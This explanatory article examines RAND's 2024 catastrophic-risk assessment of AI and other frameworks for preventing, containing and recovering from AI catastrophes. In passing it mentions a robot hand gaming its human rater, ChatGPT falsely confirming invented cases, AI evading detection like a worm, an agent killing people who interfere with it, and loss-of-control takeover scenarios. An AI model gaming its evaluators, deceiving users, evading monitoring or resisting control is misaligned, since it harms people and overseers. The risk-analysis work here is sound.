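# Reducing catastrophic risk from AI: lowering its likelihood, disrupting its mechanisms, and response and recovery

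## The four points at which a catastrophe can be averted or limited

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that the use of AI systems, or their own behaviour, leads to harm on the scale of a world war or a severe pandemic. Governments, AI companies and researchers have proposed many measures against it, from safety research before a system goes into use to emergency plans. These measures can be grouped by where they act. A measure can make the harmful event less likely, interrupt the mechanism that turns the event into harm, limit how severe the harm becomes, or improve response and recovery.

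The research organisation RAND applied this ordering to AI in a study for the US government. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of the gravest risks of the next 30 years. RAND's analysis for it, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It sorts the measures against each hazard under the same four headings, which it calls mitigation dimensions, and for AI it marks the fourth, response and recovery, "not applicable". Emergency managers often use "mitigation" only for work done before a disaster, but RAND uses it for any action that lowers the likelihood or severity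 of a harm, including work done afterwards.

### Risk, hazard and pathway

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If an event could turn out in several ways, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and severities s₁, s₂ and so on, the expected harm is p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … . A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million deaths then comes to 10,000 expected deaths, the same as a certainty of 10,000 deaths. Many people would not treat those two prospects alike, and not all experts use this formula. *Risk Perception, Communication, and Management* (Ann Bostrom, 1994) lists other formal definitions, including one based only on the seriousness of the worst possible outcome and another that weighs several features of the whole probability distribution. For classifying measures that reduce risk, the choice of formula matters less than the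 two quantities in it, since a measure can lower the probabilities, the severities, or both.

A hazard is a thing or process that could do harm, such as a volcano, a virus or an AI system. A pathway is the sequence of events by which the hazard leads to harm. Environmental scientists have long used "pathway" in this way. *Identifying and Estimating Risks*, a chapter from the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), describes estimating a risk as collecting information on the source, the chain of events that connects cause to effects, and how the response varies with the dose.

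We have most of this information for supervolcanoes. A very large eruption throws sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the resulting haze cools the planet, and harvests suffer. Willis and colleagues put the annual probability of such an eruption at 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, or roughly one eruption in 15,000 years, which is about 0.2 per cent over the 30 years that Congress asked about. They could not give a comparable estimate for AI, for which they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling of either the likelihood or the consequences.

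### What counts as a catastrophe

The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. It gives no numerical threshold, but a paper by Cernev for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, which Willis and colleagues quote, sets one at more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 meets that threshold, as do several wars and famines.

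Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, yet Cernev's threshold-based definition does not seem intended to cover them. Willis and colleagues infer that it tacitly requires a new event with a sudden onset, and they object that this appears to exclude gradual harms such as those of climate change. Their own scale for deaths has four bands (millions or fewer, tens of millions, hundreds of millions, billions or more), but they do not say at which band catastrophe begins. They also mention research in which humanity counts as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain.

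In a world of eight billion people, Cernev's threshold means one death in every 800 people, and the extinction threshold means one survivor in every 1.6 million. "Recovery" can hardly mean the same thing in both cases, because in the first, nearly all the world's hospitals, engineers and governments would remain to carry it out. Willis and colleagues have only medium confidence in what is known about how humanity recovers from a catastrophe, and low confidence where civilisation itself collapses. They define collapse as a fairly rapid loss of social and political order, generally with mass death and economic decline.

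Deaths are also a poor measure of some outcomes, so Willis and colleagues added three other kinds of consequence: damage to ecosystems, instability of economies and governments, and reduced human capability, such as the loss of bodily health or control over one's surroundings. Under their definition, an event that killed few people but brought civil society to a halt could count as catastrophic. This broader test matters for AI because several of the outcomes that worry researchers would not show up first in mortality figures.

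Those outcomes fall roughly into four kinds. In misuse, somebody deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example to help design a pathogen. System failure covers accidents, such as when an AI system controlling part of a power grid issues faulty commands. Loss of control means that people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system that acts on its own. Damage to institutions happens more slowly. Courts, markets or elections stop working properly as people hand decisions to AI systems or can no longer tell true information from false. Willis and colleagues divide the risks somewhat differently. They treat AI both as an amplifier of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and as a danger in its own right, which could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure or end in human disempowerment.

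Some pathways can be described more fully in advance than others. If a terrorist group used AI to make a virus, the AI-specific part of the pathway would end when the virus was released. The rest would be a pandemic, which epidemiologists know a lot about. Slow damage to institutions has no comparable moment, so it would be hard even to agree that an incident had begun.

### Deep uncertainty

Uncertainty about a catastrophe is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that links causes to effects, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. This is the usual definition, and it goes back to Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Kwakkel, in *Managing deep uncertainty*, puts the same three parts more plainly as how the system works, how likely its possible futures are, and how important the various outcomes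 are. A shorter version, in RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, leaves out the value of the outcomes.

Nobody knows when the next supereruption will come, but volcanologists have a model of eruptions and a rough estimate of their frequency, so the uncertainty is of an ordinary kind. Physicists understand the direct effects of nuclear weapons well, but estimates of the probability of a nuclear war this century range from negligible to above 80 per cent, according to Willis and colleagues. With AI, people also disagree about the model. Some expect a sufficiently capable system to resist correction and others do not, so the two groups would draw different pathways before assigning any probabilities. They may also dispute how to value the outcomes. Willis and colleagues point out that if a powerful manipulative force took away humanity's free will, some people would say humanity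 had continued and others would say it had ended.

Planning can go ahead despite this uncertainty. With the methods that Lempert and colleagues developed, planners examine a very wide range of plausible futures and look for near-term actions, often adjustable ones, that work well across them. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that methods built on prediction can "undermine trust and hinder good decisions" under such conditions. Lempert also co-authored the 2024 assessment. Its "not applicable" for recovery from an AI catastrophe needs a stronger argument than deep uncertainty, because these methods are meant for deeply uncertain problems.

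### Morgan's four processes

Willis and colleagues based their mitigation dimensions on an account of technological risk by M. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University. Morgan set out the framework in *Risk assessment* (1981), in the November issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Willis and colleagues cite the December sequel, also titled *Risk assessment* (1981), which adopts the framework and turns to how much risk to accept and how to manage it. *Readings in risk* (Glickman and Gough, 1990) reprinted both articles.

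Morgan's first article, which also appears in the electronic edition of *Readings in Risk* (2013), illustrates the framework with the US Mint in Denver, where visitors had noticed sound-proofing material flaking off the ceiling. Exposure processes bring people or objects into contact with the possibility of a change. In Denver, age and vibration loosened the fibres, draughts and cleaning spread them, and the smallest particles could pass deep into the lungs. Effects processes are what may happen next. If the material contained asbestos, there was a very small chance of cancer 10 or 20 years later, perhaps 15 times greater for a smoker. The Treasury said that tests had detected no airborne fibres. Whether this amounts to a risk also depends on perception, by which people become aware of a change, and evaluation, by which they judge it to be a loss. Willis and colleagues call the last process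 valuation.

Morgan uses the words "exposure" and "effects" without implying harm. For example, sulphur dioxide from a coal-burning plant may drift onto a field of alfalfa in sulphate-poor soil and increase the crop. Morgan also distinguishes three reasons why chance is involved. People may not know the values of the important variables; they may not understand the processes well enough to build a predictive model; or the processes may be inherently random, or too complex to predict in practice. The second reason is close to the first part of what Lempert, Popper and Bankes later called deep uncertainty.

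People can intervene in each process. Ann Bostrom, summarising a later version of the framework from 1993, lists the options as changing human activities, changing exposure or effects, changing perceptions and valuations, and mitigating or compensating for the costs. Willis and colleagues rearranged these options into a more chronological order: prevent the onset, disrupt the mechanism if prevention fails, reduce the severity of the effects, and recover from any remaining harm. They no longer list compensation or changing what people perceive or value as separate options.

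### The example of a solar storm

Willis and colleagues illustrate the four dimensions with a severe solar storm, in which the Sun throws out charged particles and magnetic fields. These can drive currents through long power lines on Earth and damage the high-voltage transformers that connect the lines.

Nobody can prevent a solar storm, so the measure under "reduce the likelihood of occurrence" is meant to make a disaster for the community less likely, by using less electricity or switching to other forms of energy. Willis and colleagues note that the cost could well be prohibitive. An advantage of the measure is that it requires very little knowledge. A planner has to know that the harm comes through the electricity supply, but not which component fails first.

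Disrupting the mechanism takes much more. Engineers can bury or harden equipment, but only if they know which equipment a storm damages and how. Alternatively, a control system can shut the grid down automatically, provided that a warning signal arrives early enough and someone has already chosen the signal level at which the system acts. If that level is too low, operators will cause blackouts over harmless storms, and if it is too high, the shutdown will come too late to protect the grid.

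A utility can reduce the severity of an outage by keeping spare transformers or building microgrids, small local networks that can supply power when the main grid is down. Spares are worth storing because transformers take a long time to manufacture, but a planner has to know in advance that transformers are likely to fail, and roughly how many. Microgrids require less foresight because they help in any long outage, whatever the cause.

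Response means acting during an incident to stop or contain it, and recovery means restoring what people have lost. Measures for the two include stocks of food and supplies, transport to distribute them, and crews to repair the grid. Planners need to know how many people will go without supplies, how long they will go without them, and what kind of damage the crews will face.

Willis and colleagues group the same measures by Morgan's processes in their text and by the mitigation dimensions in a table, and the two groupings do not fully match.

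| Measure | Process that Willis and colleagues link to it | Mitigation dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Use less electricity | Exposure | Likelihood of occurrence |
| Harden equipment, or power it down on warning | Exposure | Mechanism |
| Spare transformers, microgrids | None named | Severity of effects |
| Stocks of food and supplies, response operations | Human perception | Response and recovery |
| Faster repair of the grid | Human valuation | Response and recovery |

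Stored food has little to do with perception as Morgan describes it. It could just as well go under severity, since people who have enough to eat during a blackout come to less harm. The four dimensions are best understood as a practical checklist based loosely on Morgan's framework, and a measure may reasonably appear in more than one place on it.

Every measure in the example requires some knowledge of the pathway, and Willis and colleagues conclude that an assessment should describe pathways as specifically as it can. Hardening a transformer requires an understanding of the cause, while storing food requires an estimate of the consequences, and the same stocks would serve after a cyberattack or an ice storm. Not knowing how a catastrophe begins is therefore a more serious obstacle to some measures than to others. Food stocks and repair crews do depend on knowing how long the hazard will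 last and whether anything will work against the repairs. This is easy to overlook with a solar storm, because it passes within days and the crews can then mend the grid unopposed.

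## RAND's 2024 review: the options for AI and the missing recovery plans

When Willis and colleagues applied their four headings to AI, they listed six measures, all meant to prevent a catastrophe. They listed nothing that would limit the harm if one happened anyway, or help people recover from it, even though the food stocks in the solar storm example would help after many kinds of disaster.

### The Act and what Congress wanted

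Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (U.S. Congress, 2022) in June 2022. Their version would have set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk. Congress passed a revised text with support from both parties (Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*, 2024). The revised text was a small part of that year's defence authorisation act, which became law on 23 December 2022, according to govinfo, the US government's document service.

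The Act first required a risk assessment. It also requires officials to add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to each of the federal government's operational plans for disasters, and then to run an exercise to test it. The agencies that commissioned the assessment therefore had an immediate use for ideas about response and recovery. Willis and colleagues' job was only to assess the risks, but they also collected known and potential measures against each hazard because the Act's broader goal is to reduce risk. RAND announced the result on 31 October 2024 in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*.

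### What the literature search could find

The assessment is a literature review, and team members Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop covered AI. The team searched databases on 11 September 2023, more than a year before publication, for peer-reviewed papers in English from January 2013 onwards. Each paper had to match search terms for one of the six hazards, for a global catastrophe, and for either risk assessment or catastrophic risk.

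Few papers on AI met all of the review's search conditions. In the main Web of Science collection, 47,532 papers matched the terms for AI threats, but only 88 also met the other conditions. The corresponding figures were 63 in Scopus, 21 in Academic Search Complete and 16 in an index of preprints, and some papers will appear in more than one database. The review's main claim about AI is that it makes other hazards worse, yet only six of the Web of Science papers on pandemics and ten of those on nuclear war also matched the terms for AI.

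A small number of papers doesn't necessarily mean the evidence is poor. The Web of Science search found just 16 papers on supervolcanoes. Willis and colleagues could still estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt because geologists have identified 47 past supereruptions, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

The team's search terms also affected what it could find. They included words for assessing, predicting, preventing and managing risk, but none for response, recovery or resilience. This probably mattered little for nuclear war and pandemics, because specialists already knew the long literature on civil defence and public health. AI had no such tradition. Willis and colleagues did cite some newer material on AI, such as the declaration governments signed at the Bletchley Park safety summit in November 2023. Even so, the lack of recovery measures in their AI chapter is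 only weak evidence that nobody had proposed any.

### How AI could contribute to a catastrophe

Willis and colleagues argue that AI, unlike an asteroid or a volcano, does not do physical damage directly, so they describe it mainly as something that makes existing dangers worse. Someone may use it to plan an attack, or it may influence an important system in ways that conflict with human goals.

They discuss five areas of harm:

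- In nuclear war, a faulty decision-support system might wrongly report an incoming strike, and a leader might retaliate.
- In a pandemic, AI might have helped an attacker to design the pathogen, although the attacker would still have needed the physical means to make it.
- Environmental damage could come from an AI system that maximised farm output and sped up deforestation, because nobody had built the value of forests into its goal.
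- Disruption of society, government, the economy and infrastructure covers, for instance, an attack on an electricity grid that relies on AI forecasts. Fake discount offers could shift consumption into the hours of peak demand and cause power cuts.
- Human disempowerment means that people lose control to a highly capable AI system.

In most of these cases, with the clear exception of human disempowerment, AI would contribute to a kind of disaster that governments already plan for.

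### The six measures for AI

Willis and colleagues list two measures for reducing the likelihood of a catastrophe. One is to develop safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems. They take their idea of trustworthiness from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose framework includes reliability, security, explainability and accountability. Developers would pursue these qualities through training, testing and verification. Governments could set technical standards or control who can obtain the specialised hardware that large AI models need.

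Part of the difficulty is specifying what people want. Willis and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand to grab a ball, with a human observer judging its success. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, so the observer rewarded it. Incentives are another problem because a company that profits from a flawed system may not bear the consequences of its errors.

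The other measure for reducing likelihood is to pause AI development until safety protocols are in place. A pause gives safety work time to catch up, though it does not by itself make any system safer. Willis and colleagues attribute this proposal to people who find the risks too uncertain and the existing methods too weak, but do not discuss who would have to take part or how anyone would check that they had.

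The review lists four measures under disrupting the mechanisms that lead to risk. One is to assess AI in the settings where people use it, particularly those where a failure could be catastrophic, such as nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure and biotechnology. Assessment doesn't disrupt these mechanisms by itself, but it can show where barriers should go.

Human oversight of decisions in high-risk domains is a more direct barrier, because a person can refuse to act on a bad recommendation, but it works only if they notice that the recommendation is bad. Willis and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer had reportedly asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. Researchers first studied this kind of overreliance on automation in aviation and have since found it in medicine and driving.

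Monitoring after deployment should catch faults that testing missed, such as those that appear when a system meets conditions unlike those in its training data. Willis and colleagues call monitoring critical, but they say how to do it and how to detect problems are open questions. The remaining measure, keeping the ability to modify a system or roll it back, depends on monitoring because operators will not act on a fault they have not noticed.

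Several passages in the same chapter suggest that rollback might fail. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in one day because of a glitch in new trading software. Willis and colleagues fear that AI could cause market losses too quickly for anyone to reverse them. Retraining a faulty model takes time and money, and some research suggests that it can hide an error instead of removing it. Willis and colleagues also compare AI systems that might evade detection to computer worms, which can copy themselves faster than people can delete them.

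Willis and colleagues do not estimate how much any of the six measures would reduce the risk. A literature review can show that people have proposed a measure and why, but this one offers little evidence that the measures for AI work. It is also inconsistent about whether technical measures for AI exist. Willis and colleagues mention "countless technical mitigations" in the AI chapter, but claim in the final chapter that technical and logistical options exist for every hazard except AI.

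### The empty rows

In the AI column, the row for reducing the severity of effects is blank, and Willis and colleagues do not explain why. The entry for response and recovery reads "not applicable, given the uncertainty about potential pathways and outcomes". They may have meant this entry to cover both rows, but the reasoning in their text concerns only response and recovery. They filled in both rows for the other hazards.

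| Hazard | Severity of effects | Response and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | Preparedness; more public confidence in the institutions responsible | Faster development of medical countermeasures; better communication |
| Nuclear war | Shelters, evacuation, dispersal of likely targets | Stocks of food and medical supplies; arrangements to keep government running |
| Asteroid or comet | Breaking up the object in space; warnings, evacuation, general resilience | Coordination of planetary defence; evacuation, general resilience |
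| AI | No entry | "Not applicable" |

Willis and colleagues clearly did not require good evidence to list a measure. They found little evidence for assessing the risk of a deliberately engineered pathogen, and they group intentional pandemics with AI among the hazards that planners understand least, but they still listed measures for pandemics in both rows. They also listed the means of limiting damage in a nuclear war, though they call these costly and of uncertain efficacy.

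In RAND's 2024 review, the standard for including an option was lowest for supervolcanoes. Under severity, the review listed stratospheric tents to contain erupted material and "sky bots", imagined drones that would fly into an eruption and suck up ash and sulphur dioxide. Nobody has tested either idea. By that standard, even a rough proposal for keeping hospitals open during a power cut caused by an AI system would have qualified for the AI column.

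In the asteroid chapter, Willis and colleagues sort the possible responses by how much warning people would have, because nobody can say which object will next threaten a city or where it will land. With hours to go, authorities can tell residents to leave and call out local emergency crews. With weeks, they can carry out a full evacuation and bring in help from other countries, and with years they can relocate industries and institutions. Planners for AI incidents could also use warning time to prepare a response without knowing the details of the event. Their task would be harder, though, because AI could cause several very different kinds of damage, while asteroid planners know what an impact does to the ground beneath it.

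### The argument for "not applicable"

Willis and colleagues justify the entry in two sentences at the end of their discussion of AI measures. With two unstated steps filled in, the second and the fourth, their argument runs as follows:

1. AI could lead to a global catastrophe through many pathways that nobody has defined.
2. Reviewing how society might recover from a catastrophe requires knowledge of the pathways and their outcomes.
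3. It is therefore impractical, and perhaps impossible, to review how society might recover from an AI catastrophe.
4. If it is impractical to review the measures under a heading, the heading does not apply.
5. Response and recovery therefore does not apply to AI.

The opening premise holds for some pathways but not for others. Willis and colleagues draw this distinction in a chart of the quality of evidence for each hazard. It has one entry for AI's effects on existing risks and another for unaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can match or outdo people at a broad range of mental tasks and whose goals conflict with theirs. They do not draw the same distinction when they write "not applicable".

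If AI helped to start a nuclear war, survivors would need the food, medical supplies and working government already listed in the nuclear column. If it helped someone cause a pandemic, doctors would need new vaccines and treatments quickly, as they would in any pandemic. If it disrupted the electricity supply, the microgrids and repair crews from the solar storm example would be useful. The assessment has much less on recovering from lasting damage to political life, and nothing specific on recovering from human disempowerment.

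These borrowed measures might not be enough, because an attacker could use AI to choose a pathogen that existing drugs do not treat, or to cause several emergencies at once. These possibilities are a reason to test the existing plans against AI scenarios, which planners can do only after accepting that recovery applies to AI.

The second step also requires knowledge that recovery does not always need. Willis and colleagues expect work on social resilience, government capacity and civil defence to help against many, possibly all, of the hazards they consider. They therefore recommend a portfolio of measures, some of which would also protect against surprises. The stored food in the solar storm example is one such measure.

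If undefined pathways ruled out recovery measures, they should also rule out most of the measures that Willis and colleagues list. In the solar storm example, disrupting the mechanism requires more knowledge of the pathway than storing food does. Yet for AI, they list four measures for disrupting the mechanism and none for recovery. Those four are possible because they are general. For example, an operator can keep an earlier version of a system ready without knowing what will go wrong with the new one. Recovery measures can be general in the same way.

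The weakest step is the one from "impractical to review" to "not applicable", which suggests that there is no work to do. "Not assessed" would have been accurate, and officials would have known that somebody still had to do the work.

Willis and colleagues also justify their conclusion only by considering how society might recover, but they extend it to response without giving a reason. Withdrawing an AI system after "adverse outcomes" is a form of response, so they did find a response measure for AI, but they placed it under mechanisms.

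The review's general method makes the entry harder to explain. It describes how each hazard leads to harm instead of concentrating on probabilities, partly because this shows which links in a causal chain people understand. In an AI-assisted pandemic, people poorly understand how much the AI would help the attacker, but recovery depends mostly on the later stages, which are familiar.

Where research cannot remove the uncertainty, RAND's 2024 review closes by recommending the methods for deep uncertainty that Lempert helped develop, along with games and exercises for planners. It names AI as one of the hazards for which this advice is especially relevant.

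### What can be said in RAND's defence

The entry looks more reasonable if the AI column covers only measures specific to AI. Treatment for pandemic victims belongs in the pandemic column, even if AI helped design the pathogen, and repeating it under AI would add little. On this reading, Willis and colleagues never meant to deny that people could recover from an AI-assisted pandemic. But the reason they gave was uncertainty, and a planner who read only the AI column would not know that the useful measures were elsewhere.

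The lack of evidence is a more direct defence of leaving out recovery measures. Willis and colleagues had set out to summarise published research, and so little of it covered AI catastrophes that a list of such measures would have been largely their own guesses. Because the report was for the federal government, agencies might have trusted those guesses too much, and spent money on them or assumed that somebody had dealt with the problem.

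This fits another of their recommendations, that governments should write plans for the hazards they understand well and fund research on the rest. For hazards like AI, they expect officials will need new kinds of response, new methods and stronger institutions before they can manage the risk. This order of work is sensible and would justify an entry such as "research needed", but it is hard to reconcile with the sky bots.

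"Not applicable" may be the right label for one outcome, an AI system taking control permanently. Nobody would then be able to restore what people had lost, so prevention would be the only useful kind of measure. Because the outcome itself rules out recovery, this would be true even if researchers understood the pathway perfectly. The same reasoning does not apply to a pandemic, a failed electricity grid, or a temporary loss of control in which people might still regain it.

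### The judgement about the next 30 years

Willis and colleagues may also have given recovery little attention because they did not expect anyone to need it soon. In 2024 they saw "no compelling evidence" that AI could take control from people within the next 30 years, and they described hypotheses about how this might lead to catastrophe as thought exercises. They also found inadequate evidence that AI's effects on other hazards would lead to a global catastrophe in that period.

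The cited support for the judgement about a takeover is thin, consisting of one work on AI consciousness and one on whether the "emergent abilities" of language models, which seem to appear suddenly as the models grow, are a mirage. Answering these questions wouldn't settle the matter, because a system could take control even if it weren't conscious or its abilities had grown gradually.

Willis and colleagues also report a study in which 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, which is within the 30 years, at 5 per cent. Willis and colleagues treat such figures as a record of what people in the field believe, and say they would have low confidence in any probability estimate for a risk this poorly understood. Their caution is fair, and it applies equally to estimates close to zero.

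The judgement also reflects when it was made. Willis and colleagues include GPT-4, PaLM and BERT among their examples of language models, and they describe a disagreement over whether rapid progress would continue. It has continued, and companies now run far more capable models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. This makes it harder than it was in 2023 to doubt that AI could become capable enough to be dangerous.

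Willis and colleagues were also unsure what a highly capable system would have to do, once people had lost control of it, to cause a global catastrophe. Progress in capability does not remove that doubt. Recovery planners need an answer too, because they have to know what the system has damaged and whether it is still running before they can send in repair crews.

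## Other classifications and the arithmetic of layered defences

RAND's four headings follow a catastrophe from its onset to its aftermath. Other researchers divide the subject by the systems that break down, the defences that have to fail, the steps that lead from an AI system to harm, or the type of control an organisation uses. Most of these schemes include response to or recovery from an AI incident. One also gives a formula for the combined effect of several defences, but the formula is easy to misuse when the defences tend to fail at the same time.

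### How a local disaster becomes a global one

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes a catastrophe by the critical system it damages, the mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and the human failures to prevent or limit the damage or its spread. The classification treats spread separately because damage in one region, such as a failed harvest, is far from a global catastrophe. A critical system is one whose disturbance beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These systems range from physical systems, through the cells and organs of the body, to technological systems such as food supply and health care. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, the critical system is the food system, the spread mechanism is dust that blocks sunlight, and the human failure is that nobody could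 deflect the asteroid.

Avin and colleagues placed eight scenarios, including weaponised AI, in a grid of critical systems and spread mechanisms, which shows what different hazards have in common. Asteroid impacts, supereruptions and nuclear war could all darken the sky for years, so ways of producing food with little sunlight would help after any of them. Critical digital systems are another shared weak point. A computer worm could spread failures through hospitals, mines and power stations at the speed of digital communication, and many of the same preparations would help whether a person or an AI system had released it.

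The grid does not cover human failures because including them would have multiplied the number of scenarios. A natural pandemic is one scenario in the grid, but it would become several if planners separated cases by who failed and how. Fukushima is an example of a human failure, since the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry also had the job of promoting it.

Avin and colleagues consider conventional disaster response, including recovery and compensation, inadequate for threats that leave little time to react and no second chance. Unlike RAND's reason for doubting recovery, theirs depends on the speed and permanence of the harm, so it applies only to some pathways.

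*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) starts from a different puzzle: harmful events with some new feature happen all the time, yet hardly any could kill everyone. The paper explains this by three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction, since a few survivors might be able to rebuild. "Response" here includes preparations that reduce the damage as well as action during an incident, while "resilience" covers only the last step before extinction.

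Each risk then gets three labels, one for how it gets past each layer. The label for the middle layer depends on how the damage grows. The damage may be enormous from the start, as with an asteroid, grow in a few big jumps, or cascade through many small steps, as in an epidemic. Cascades usually give people the most chances to respond, if someone notices them early. Big jumps give fewer chances, but blocking just one can achieve a great deal.

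One of the five worked examples from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues is an AI agent that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives. They label the last stage of this scenario an "agency" risk, in which somebody or something deliberately tries to reach every survivor. Unlike dust or a virus, such an opponent can anticipate people's survival plans and act against them. The researchers still suggest isolated, permanently staffed underground refuges, although this kind of opponent is the most likely to search for them.

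### The steps from an AI system to harm

Both of those schemes cover every kind of global catastrophe. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, drew up a chain specifically for AI:

1. Development: someone creates an AI capability.
2. Diffusion: the capability becomes available to users.
3. Use: someone uses it in a way that could do harm, on purpose or not.
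4. Initial harm: the use leads to a harmful event.
5. Impact: the event has further consequences, such as deaths or economic losses.

Measures at the first two steps change which capabilities exist and who has them. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the remaining steps adaptation, and divide them into avoidance, defence and remedy. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal tries to get into a company's systems by sending messages tailored to particular employees. Suppose the company makes weapons and the criminal wants to sell its secrets to a foreign state. For avoidance, the company can make its employees' names and contact details hard to find. For defence, it can train staff to recognise the messages and let very few people see the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep some false documents on its servers, so that the stolen files are less useful to the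 buyer.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation will matter more as AI becomes cheaper to develop. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million at least in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Governments can supervise a handful of large developers, but supervising thousands of small ones would be impractical and, in their view, undesirable. A companion article, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, compares adaptation with road safety. Although the number of vehicles kept growing, deaths began to fall around 1970 thanks to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving.

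Bernardi and colleagues' framework has remedies for two outcomes that had none in RAND's AI column. After a cyberattack on infrastructure, hospitals could use backup power while engineers followed a rehearsed plan to restart the grid. If AI systems had gradually taken over important decisions in companies and government, public agencies could remove the harmful systems from those roles, much as competition authorities intervene against companies. They offer these remedies as illustrations and make no claim about how well they would work. Removing AI systems from those roles assumes that the agencies still have enough authority to do so, so this remedy fits a partial loss of control much better than a complete one. The paper came out after RAND's database search, but it shows that people could list such measures without knowing the details of the incident.

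In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) makes the five-link chain concrete for six risks, with a flowchart for each that leads from a hazard through an event to its consequences. Chin then considers where people could place measures, upstream near the source of the hazard or downstream nearer the harm.

| Risk | Event in Chin's example | Where the measures go |
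|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Someone releases an agent designed with AI | Upstream limits on the design tool; downstream action against a pandemic |
| Cyberattack | An attacker uses a capable model | Upstream limits on the model; downstream cyber defence and damage limitation |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent system makes bioweapons and drones | Mainly upstream, including a halt to development |
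| Gradual loss of control | AI displaces human labour | Mainly downstream, in the economy and society |
| Environmental damage | Data centres use more carbon-intensive energy | Efficient computing upstream; clean energy and carbon removal downstream |
| Conflict between states | Almost any trigger, once an AI race has raised tensions | Mainly in relations between governments |

The table shows how much the usefulness of late measures depends on the pathway. In a gradual loss of control, each step brings benefits that people want, so there is little to block early on and most measures have to come later. In a sudden loss of control, Chin agrees with RAND that nearly everything depends on prevention. Chin had to take that pathway from a work of fiction, explaining that people who worry about a sudden takeover focus on preventing it and seldom work out what would physically happen. This shortage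 of scenarios may partly explain why there are few late measures for this risk.

Chin's flowcharts weaken but don't refute the claim that the pathways are undefined. Chin gives one scenario for each risk, assigns no probabilities, and acknowledges that other routes are plausible. Some of the pathways are also not really chains. Chin describes gradual loss of control as non-linear, meaning many systems interact and feed back on one another, and compares it with the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. That day, trading algorithms reacted to one large sale and to each other, wiping out almost $1 trillion in value before prices rebounded, all within half an hour.

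### Sorting measures by type of control

A company assigning responsibility for safety may care more about who carries out a measure than about where it acts. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and researchers for *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, a project led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They tried several ways of sorting the measures, including by the risk each one addresses, and settled on four types of control. Operational processes, such as testing and monitoring, account for 295 measures, governance and oversight for 248, transparency and accountability for 171, and technical and security controls for 101. The other 16 did not fit any of the four types.

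The MIT team divided the four types into 23 subcategories. One of these, incident response and recovery, contains 30 measures from nine of the documents, compared with 127 for testing and auditing. So by 2025 recovery was a recognised but small category in work on AI risk. The MIT team defines the category as containing harm and restoring safe operations after an incident. This mostly means a company getting its own systems back in order, which is a much smaller job than restoring a country's food supply or courts.

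The counts are a poor guide to how much attention each kind of measure deserves. Two documents, from the US standards institute and the British government, supplied 373 of the 831 measures, and a document that splits one task into ten items inflates its category's total. Saeri and colleagues warn against treating frequency as importance, and they did not assess how effective the measures are or how they interact. Many source documents also do not specify which risk a measure is for. This makes it hard to find gaps with the scheme, because an organisation could have controls of all four types and still have no plan for responding once people have been harmed.

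### Where rollback belongs

Rollback, which means withdrawing an AI system or returning it to an earlier version, lands in a different place in almost every scheme.

| Classification | Place of rollback |
|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | Disrupting the mechanism |
| Avin and colleagues | No category for measures, but not rolling back in time would be a failure of mitigation |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Prevention or response, depending on the timing |
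| Bernardi and colleagues | Diffusion, and so outside adaptation; remedy if it removes a harmful AI decision-maker |
| Chin | Upstream or downstream, depending on the pathway |
| Saeri and colleagues | Operational process, under incident response and recovery |

Only Willis and colleagues and the MIT team mention rollback by name. The other places follow from how the authors define their categories.

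Most of the disagreement is about timing. Suppose an AI system controlling part of a power grid starts issuing faulty commands. If the operator withdraws the system before anyone loses power, this rollback prevents the harm. If the operator acts after the first blackout, the same action is a response that keeps the blackout from spreading. Rollback doesn't restore power in either case, so it isn't strictly recovery, even though the MIT team lists it under a heading that includes the word "recovery".

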